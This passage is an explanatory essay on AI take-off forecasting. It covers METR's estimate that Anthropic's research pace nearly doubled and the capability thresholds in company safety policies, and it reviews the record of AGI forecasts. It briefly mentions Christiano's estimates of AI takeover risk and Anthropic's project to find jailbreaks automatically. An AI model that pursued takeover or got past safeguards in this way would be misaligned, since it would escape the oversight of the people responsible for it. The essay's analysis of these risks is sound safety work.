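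Anthropic's figures are consistent with this view. Naam notes that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but that the company reports none that AI completed autonomously. Skilled people still have to set the direction and get the AI back on track. If engineering becomes nearly effortless but judgement does not, judgement will limit overall progress, as in Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts.

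### Signs that the loop is strengthening

Those who expect take-off soon reply that an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest ones. Cunningham and colleagues accept that each step in capability probably adds more to research than the one before. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

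The gains that Anthropic's staff report have recently doubled. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that would put the loop above its threshold if the models gained fewer than about 4.5 ECI points in the same few months. But such reports are weak evidence, as METR warned, and a quickly improving model could easily have gained more points than that.

METR's November finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is stronger evidence that something has changed. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, the report's four authors include Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who had also worked on the September paper. The two results are consistent, because growth sustains itself only if it would keep accelerating with people, chips and money held fixed, and at Anthropic all three were changing. A company can also get a large one-time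 speed-up when it starts using AI throughout its research. The doubling shows that AI research can accelerate sharply, but not that p is above 1.

Christiano draws a more alarming conclusion. A few years ago he put the chance of a singularity at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), a post by Mowshowitz, reports that Christiano now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. Christiano said the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting much slower progress. He cites METR's report as one reason for his new view, and stresses that the pace doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power.

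His other main reason is AI's recent performance in mathematics and computer science. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention. The comparison is weakest on computing power, because a proof needs no experiments, and experiments are the likely obstacle in the models of the loop.

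Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, told an audience in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. He added that nobody has a quantitative model for estimating the risk.

Mowshowitz finds Christiano's picture, apart from the timing, remarkably close to the one he might have drawn in 2016. But the timing affects whether take-off would be slow by Christiano's own test, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled during 2028, no four-year doubling could have come first, because output has been growing by only a few per cent a year. Take-off would count as slow only if construction, regulation and the like held the economy back for several years after superintelligence arrived. Christiano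 now sees very little chance of a transition that looks smooth.

A gradual take-off gives useful warning only if it lasts longer than the necessary safety work. Christiano thinks AI could soon produce ten years of progress in one year. The signs that gradualists expect over a decade would then all appear within about a year, and planners who waited for them would have time only for work that takes months. Christiano said it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away.

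## The case for acting on measured thresholds instead of dates

Developers who can't tell whether dangerous AI is three months away or twelve could agree to act on what their systems can do. A company picks a level of ability, called a capability threshold, that would make stronger safeguards necessary. It then tests its models and promises to have the safeguards ready by the time one reaches the threshold. If progress is slow, the company doesn't pay for safeguards years before it needs them. The promise takes effect sooner if progress is fast, and nobody has to revise a forecast first.

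Thresholds also let people cooperate while they disagree about timing. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 and someone who expects one in 2045 would never agree on a deadline for protecting AI models from foreign spies, but they could agree that the protection must be in place before the models can do most of a company's research.

AI companies have thresholds for several dangers, including hacking and help with biological weapons. The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research matter most for take-off. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold of this kind, so there is now one case to learn from.

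### What the two companies promised

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It meets the threshold for the pace of research when AI's help lets it make two years of progress in one. The 2025 version of the policy measured progress by effective training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic took the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 as normal and estimated it at about 35-fold a year. Two such years in one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Either observed or projected growth that fast would meet the threshold.

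That version also had a lower threshold, for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. At the higher threshold, Anthropic would need security good enough to keep governments from stealing its models. By 2026 the company relied more on public documents. It publishes risk reports, in which it makes its case for how dangerous its models are, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of safeguards it plans to build. These documents commit Anthropic more firmly to explaining its position than to any particular safeguard.

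OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls in place. A model is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

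Anthropic would therefore act when the pace of progress doubles, while OpenAI's Critical level requires either a fivefold increase or a superhuman research scientist. Such a scientist is close to what forecasters mean by a SAR, so a company that waits for the Critical level may already be in take-off. Waiting for the fivefold increase could take even longer. If OpenAI spends three months confirming that research is running five times as fast as in 2024, it will make fifteen months of progress, at the 2024 rate, while it checks, so any useful warning has to come from the lower level, High.

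### How much time a threshold can buy

A planner who relies on a threshold no longer needs to know T, the time until onset, but she still needs S, the time it takes to build the safeguard. Suppose the threshold lies G years of progress, at the old pace, below the level at which the safeguard becomes essential. If research now runs *a* times as fast, models will cover that distance in G/a years. The company also needs some time, L, to establish that it has crossed the threshold. If it starts building the safeguard only then, it will finish in time if

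S < G/a − L

METR began its study of Anthropic on 12 August 2026 and published it on 5 November, about 2.8 months later, which is a realistic figure for L. The table uses that figure and assumes the threshold was set one year of ordinary progress ahead of the danger. The faster paces are METR's estimate for Anthropic and the two ends of that estimate's 95% interval.

| Pace of progress | From threshold to danger | Left after the assessment |
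|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 8.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 1.9 times | 6.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 2.8 times | 4.3 months | 1.5 months |

A threshold therefore gives the least warning when progress is fastest. The table also overstates the warning time, because it assumes that the pace stops rising once the company crosses the threshold.

One value for S, seven and a half months, comes from Anthropic's own record. In February 2026 the company set out to build an automated system that could find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give 6 October as the completion date, almost three months ahead of target. The project tested only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. In the table, a project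 that takes seven and a half months finishes in time only at the old pace.

Anthropic started that project without waiting for a threshold, and set a target date of 1 January 2027. A company can prepare a safeguard before its models reach a threshold, but then it has to estimate when they will reach it. It could also set the threshold lower and accept more false alarms, but to choose the level it would need to know how fast progress will be. Thresholds thus replace a forecast of when take-off will start with a forecast of the pace of progress over the next year or so. This is easier, though Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests it is still hard.

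### Anthropic's reports before the study

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR objected to the staff survey and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

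METR also noted that Anthropic's argument covered full automation but not the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. By METR's account, that is what happened at Anthropic over the next six months. METR had asked for more "leading indicators", measurements that would change before the danger arrived.

Anthropic's next estimates gave no better warning. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median researcher said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that the typical figure for Claude Mythos Preview, the next major model, was four times. One of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it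 discussed the answers with the respondents.

Anthropic estimated at the time that the fourfold productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger before AI doubled the overall pace of progress, which implies a gain of roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether the fourfold gain was real, and argues that progress would much more than double if people worked 40 times as fast. By October, staff were reporting gains of about 12 times, and METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled. If both figures are right, the pace doubled with less than a third of the gain Anthropic had thought necessary. The comparison is rough because it relies on staff opinion, but an error of that size would make a threshold look much further away than it was.

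In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR read public and private versions of that report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the American broadcaster KSL. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But if those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, as METR thought plausible, the public learned of it 16 weeks later.

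### How METR measured the pace

METR's staff worked at Anthropic until 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models without charge, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR most of the information METR requested, withholding a small number of items it considered too sensitive. METR received test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, and figures for its spending on AI agents. METR could also see how many people worked on each kind of research, how much code they produced, and how much progress the company credited to particular staff. Mowshowitz, who quotes the study at length, adds that two of Anthropic's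 best-informed researchers on the subject met METR often.

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR explains that this means the company's models improved as much in the past year as in the previous two.

The 95% interval around that figure covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the early scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic is not real.

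The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models behind METR's estimate, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A threshold that applied only to released models could easily have missed the change.

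METR's result was surprising because research has diminishing returns and training compute was not growing faster, so a large acceleration should have required a large increase in some other input. METR concluded that this input was now mainly AI, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs that this would soon change.

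METR's figures are too imprecise to show whether AI alone had doubled the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the total pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to have doubled it, and 2.25 is well inside METR's interval. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average from 2018 to 2024.

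A one-year average is also lower than the current pace if the pace is still rising. For example, if the pace rose steadily from 1 in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 over the next twelve months, it would have reached 2.8 by the end. METR itself put the October 2026 pace at about 2, but warned that it might be underestimating the acceleration, partly because some growth rates had recently risen further.

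### Why staff opinions mislead

METR already had reason to distrust the 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, because it had once run an experiment comparing people's perceived speedup with their actual speedup.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to learn how close AI was to automating the work of a research engineer, though it would have been easier to ask people at AI companies how much faster they felt. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers made their estimates before this decision, any habit of guessing too low would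 affect both groups of tasks alike.

The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) reports that experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings than the developers had.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The developers mostly used the tools of early 2025, and they averaged almost five years' experience with their projects, so they had less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer would. METR warned at the time that the result might soon change. The more lasting finding is that skilled people could use AI for hours, see how long each task took, and still be wrong about whether the AI had helped.

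When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models, many developers had come to dislike working without AI so much that they declined to take part or left out the tasks on which AI would help most. One told METR (2026) that he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and AI only two. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do seem to speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest, but that the method has become unreliable. Finding people willing to work without AI for a fair comparison gets harder as AI becomes more helpful.

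So researchers have gone back to asking people, despite the known problems. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The wording of a question can therefore change the answer by a factor of two. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

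The gains at Anthropic may still be real. If its staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion as the developers did, a reported 12-fold gain would really be about eightfold. That is still far more than the doubling METR found for the company as a whole. Most of the difference between the reported gain and METR's figure must have other causes, such as work that AI can't speed up or extra tasks that staff take on only because AI makes them easy.

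Counting output avoids asking for opinions, but the count still needs interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much. AI can easily produce long code, so that assumption may well be wrong.

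A company that uses staff opinions to decide whether it has crossed a threshold could act too early if staff exaggerate, or too late if managers learn of the exaggeration and dismiss a real increase. Changes in the answers are probably more informative than their level, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out. In 2026 the reported gain rose from 2 to 12 in about eight months. The questions varied, but that trend deserved more attention than any single answer.

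### What outsiders could not check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything in it that wasn't already public. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose where they relied on removed material. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence and the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a good one, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret what it saw.

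The evidence on bottlenecks was particularly hard to assess. METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no significant ones that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic removed much of this analysis. METR had little confidence in the finding because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detail.

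How much time a threshold gives depends on bottlenecks. If the company soon runs short of computing power for experiments, the pace may stay near 2 for years, and safeguards that take a long time to develop could still be ready. If nothing holds it back, the next doubling might come within months. METR's study thus gave fairly good evidence that the pace had risen, but much weaker evidence about what would happen next, which is what a planner most needs to know. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

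### Whether the warning came in time

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it first wrote in its investor filings that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in a second amendment, on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met it, though the company was not certain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's research as a whole.

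| When (2026) | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Very low risk from automated research |
| May | METR | The February report does not adequately support that conclusion |
| August | Anthropic | Threshold not reached |
| Late September | Anthropic | Research at least 1.5 times as fast |
| 5 November | METR | Progress about 1.9 times as fast |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 has probably not met the threshold |
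| 10 November | Anthropic | The company has met the threshold |

Between 10 and 14 weeks passed from "not reached" to "met". The September figure, which Mowshowitz takes from the documents for Claude Opus 5.5, was a hint that the threshold was close, but it came only about seven weeks before the end of that period. Someone who began the seven-and-a-half-month jailbreak project on the day of the August report would have finished it in spring 2027.

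In the filing, Anthropic said that its determination was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This was the cautious choice and is how an early warning should work. But the threshold was supposed to make forecasts unnecessary, and Anthropic had to use one to decide that it had met the threshold because the measurements were too uncertain to settle the question.

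Anthropic's actions suggest that its safeguards were not ready for the next generation of models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was adding more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was meeting a higher standard it had set itself.

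Anthropic deserves credit for raising its standard, but the order of events is a problem for anyone who would rely on thresholds alone. The company was still strengthening its protection against theft in the same season that it announced it had met the threshold. The 2025 version of its policy would have required that protection when the threshold was met. McCandlish also promised a report on the company's pace and its standing under the policy, along with new safety measures, "in the coming weeks". The filing gave the company's standing, and the delay provided some of the measures.

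Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. The model reportedly reached High on self-improvement, though that rating is less well documented than Anthropic's determination. If the reports are right, OpenAI's 2025 rules require strong security controls. At the next level up, the company has to stop development. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured its pace as METR measured Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell how many months separate the two levels.

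In 2026, thresholds worked best for protections that a company can improve quickly once it decides to. In six weeks, a hundred engineers can fix many security flaws and move models to more secure computers. But some alignment research takes years, so anyone who needs it has to start long before a model comes near a threshold.

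## How accurate forecasts of AI timing have been

A research project that takes several years has to rely on a forecast made several years ahead. Most such forecasts can't be scored yet. Nobody can say in 2026 whether a prediction of AGI by 2045 is right, and the only predictions that have clearly failed are those whose dates have already passed. Researchers can still check whether forecasters agree with one another and how well they predicted smaller steps towards AGI.

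### Predictions since 1950

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, drawn from 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range, or the year to which they assigned a 50% chance. The experts often disagreed by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala used these dates to test two popular theories about forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. The researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it. The second theory is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, which is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for a failed prediction to embarrass her during her career.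 The predictions fit this theory better. Of the 62 classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else.

That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for expertise. The misread column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 entries in it read "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. Five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, so Armstrong and Sotala were partly comparing experts with themselves. They accepted the correction.

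Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among people working on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The cluster still appears, though it is weak among the other AI researchers, and Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a list of 65 AI predictions, with duplicates and other doubtful entries removed. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because those with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

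A planner may know which way a group of forecasters leans and still not know how much to correct for it. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in 2021 Eli Lifland forecast AGI for 2060, partly because he thought people who work on AI and AI safety are generally biased towards early dates. He has since moved his date about thirty years earlier. If take-off does start within a few years, the AGI researchers of the 2000s will have been more accurate than their more cautious colleagues.

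The resemblance between failed predictions and current ones is also weaker evidence against the current ones than it looks. Only predictions that named a date before 2012 can have failed by then, so the failures should mostly be short-range predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that if the failures look like the full set of predictions, earlier forecasters were probably making a somewhat different kind of prediction. Their failures would then count less against current forecasters, but a direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 shows little difference between them.

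Armstrong and Sotala give theoretical reasons to doubt AGI forecasts, independent of the spreadsheet. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, but people who predict AGI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Managers can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work (grind) will take, but nobody can say when a mathematician will have the idea (insight) that solves a famous problem. A forecast of AGI is therefore reliable only to the extent that building AGI takes grind rather than insight.

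### Asking the researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if nothing disrupted scientific progress. A similar survey a year earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, had put the 50% date thirteen years later, at 2060.

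The choice of question affected the forecasts far more than the year's events did. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines beating people at every task. But an occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, perhaps after some delay.

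Survey answers also depend on the form of the question. A survey can ask how likely AGI is by a given year, or in which year it becomes 50% likely, and a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both. Respondents' answers differed so much between the two that AI Futures Project took it as a sign that most experts hadn't thought hard about the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The review shows how far experts differ even on a sharply defined event. When asked in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

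The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by questioning the same panel repeatedly and comparing its answers with those of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. For experts, that means half of the 80%, or roughly a 40% chance, falls by 2050, so their median without this assumption would be later than 2050.

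This definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that excels only at AI research could start take-off. Someone could therefore expect take-off in 2028 and this kind of AGI in 2045 without contradiction, if she thought that take-off would be slow or that AI would take much longer to surpass professionals in a few occupations.

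The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to check. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Naam puts that model's time horizon at 4 hours, which would exceed all three forecasts almost eight months before the end of 2026.

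The experts' median forecast for an 80% horizon of eight hours was also 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is around ten hours, and the experts' forecast was more than three years too late. This is only a rough check, because METR had changed its tasks by then. But the institute itself concluded in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

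Some of the panel's answers are also easy to misread. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel, critics objected that the institute had reported this figure as the probability of the scenario itself. An expert could expect a quarter of her colleagues to choose the "rapid" scenario while thinking it very unlikely. The institute reworded its report.

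### Estimating the date from the brain

Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when people could afford it. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated in 1988 how many operations a human brain performs each second and predicted AGI for 2010. In 1999 he changed his prediction to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

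Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, refined the method in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". She asked how much computation it would take to *train* a system comparable to the brain, since most of the effort that creates an AI's abilities goes into training. She then forecast how cheap computation would become, how much a company would be willing to spend on one training run, and how far improved algorithms would reduce the computation needed. From these she estimated when a company could first afford enough computation, with a median of 2050. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a somewhat less demanding definition of the AI she was forecasting.

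A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation but had underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had based the 30% estimate mainly on a single paper about one image-recognition task.

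Algorithms take 26 years to become a thousand times more efficient if they improve by 30% a year, but a little over six if they improve by 200%. One badly measured input can therefore move a forecast by two decades, even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. Tom Davidson's later model, which built on Cotra's, is similarly sensitive. It first gave 2040, and AI Futures Project reports that updating its figures for computing and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

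These errors fit Armstrong and Sotala's distinction well. Cotra was right about data centres and chips, where progress is mostly grind, and wrong about algorithms, where it depends more on new ideas. The AI Futures Project thinks the approach has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people said at the time. That seems right for Kurzweil and Legg, if current forecasts are anywhere near right, but Moravec used roughly the same idea and gave dates thirty years apart.

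### How one team's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed forecasting record of any group, because its members publish their old forecasts alongside the new ones. It became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *AI 2027* called predicting how superhuman AI would go an impossible task, and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that superhuman AI would depart even further from past cases.

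The title *AI 2027* misled many readers, because 2027 was the team's most likely year for AGI and not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that the other members' medians were later. It suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

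When the forecast dates moved later again that winter, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years. Kokotajlo's team complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

The table tracks only that milestone, which the team defines as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). In April 2026 the team moved its dates a year and a half earlier, so the entries for that month are its previous dates minus that amount.

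| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (team's range) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (team's range) |

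Even here, the milestone is not fully constant. The team had to infer some of Kokotajlo's medians for earlier years from statements about other milestones, such as the point of no return or the automation of remote jobs. In August 2026, its members also admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. The new model's estimate for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's, and the group said that changes to the modelling had moved its views more than new evidence had. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. The result clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that an automated coder was at most five years away, but he decided that his intuition was probably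 wrong and mostly went with the model.

In April 2026, the team then moved its dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, after models did better than expected on METR's tests. It also compared *AI 2027* with events and judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the story's pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team itself estimated that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of what the story predicted for that point.

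By August the overall figure had risen to between 70 and 90%, and the dates had moved slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, how much AI helps programmers, and company revenue. He was struck that they gave nearly the same answer, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But Lifland and colleagues cautioned that they might have unconsciously biased their choice of inputs towards their existing views, and disclosed that Kokotajlo had set one of his inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

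Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up research 1.7-fold, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of that by November had been below 4%. Research speed-up had been the measure furthest behind the scenario in the spring, and the team had revised it downwards in December.

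When something happens that a model gave only a 4% chance, a planner should trust the model less. One such surprise doesn't prove that the model is bad, because someone who makes 25 such forecasts should expect one of the unlikely events to happen. Suppose that in August the planner put a 20% chance on the model badly understating how much AI speeds up research. She thought a speed-up of 1.7 was 30% likely if the model had this flaw and 4% likely if it was sound. Once the speed-up appears, the chance that the model was flawed rises from 20% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.032), or about 65%. The team reached a similar conclusion. But if METR has overestimated the acceleration, there may have been no surprise.

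### What the forecasters had in common

Other specialists were surprised too. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz finds this odd, pointing out in thezvi that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he describes many of the November revisions as changes people should have made months before.

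He has a point, but the forecasters had some excuse. A company that is about to sell shares has an interest in sounding impressive, and outsiders had no way to check its figures until METR went in. This problem is likely to get worse as take-off approaches. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in late summer 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use. The researchers largely agreed on the order in which AI would take over research work, but not on when. Those at the leading companies were more inclined than the academics to expect explosive growth. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so this split may partly reflect who agreed to talk.

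Since so little of the evidence is public, forecasters tend to rely on the same few pieces. For example, NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic now thinks full recursive self-improvement will more likely become possible in 2027, having previously favoured 2028. He cited recent AI results in mathematics that seemed creative to him and a new test of research taste called TasteVal. P-Zero Research, which made the test, compared AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost, but the test covers designing and interpreting experiments, not choosing which problem to study.

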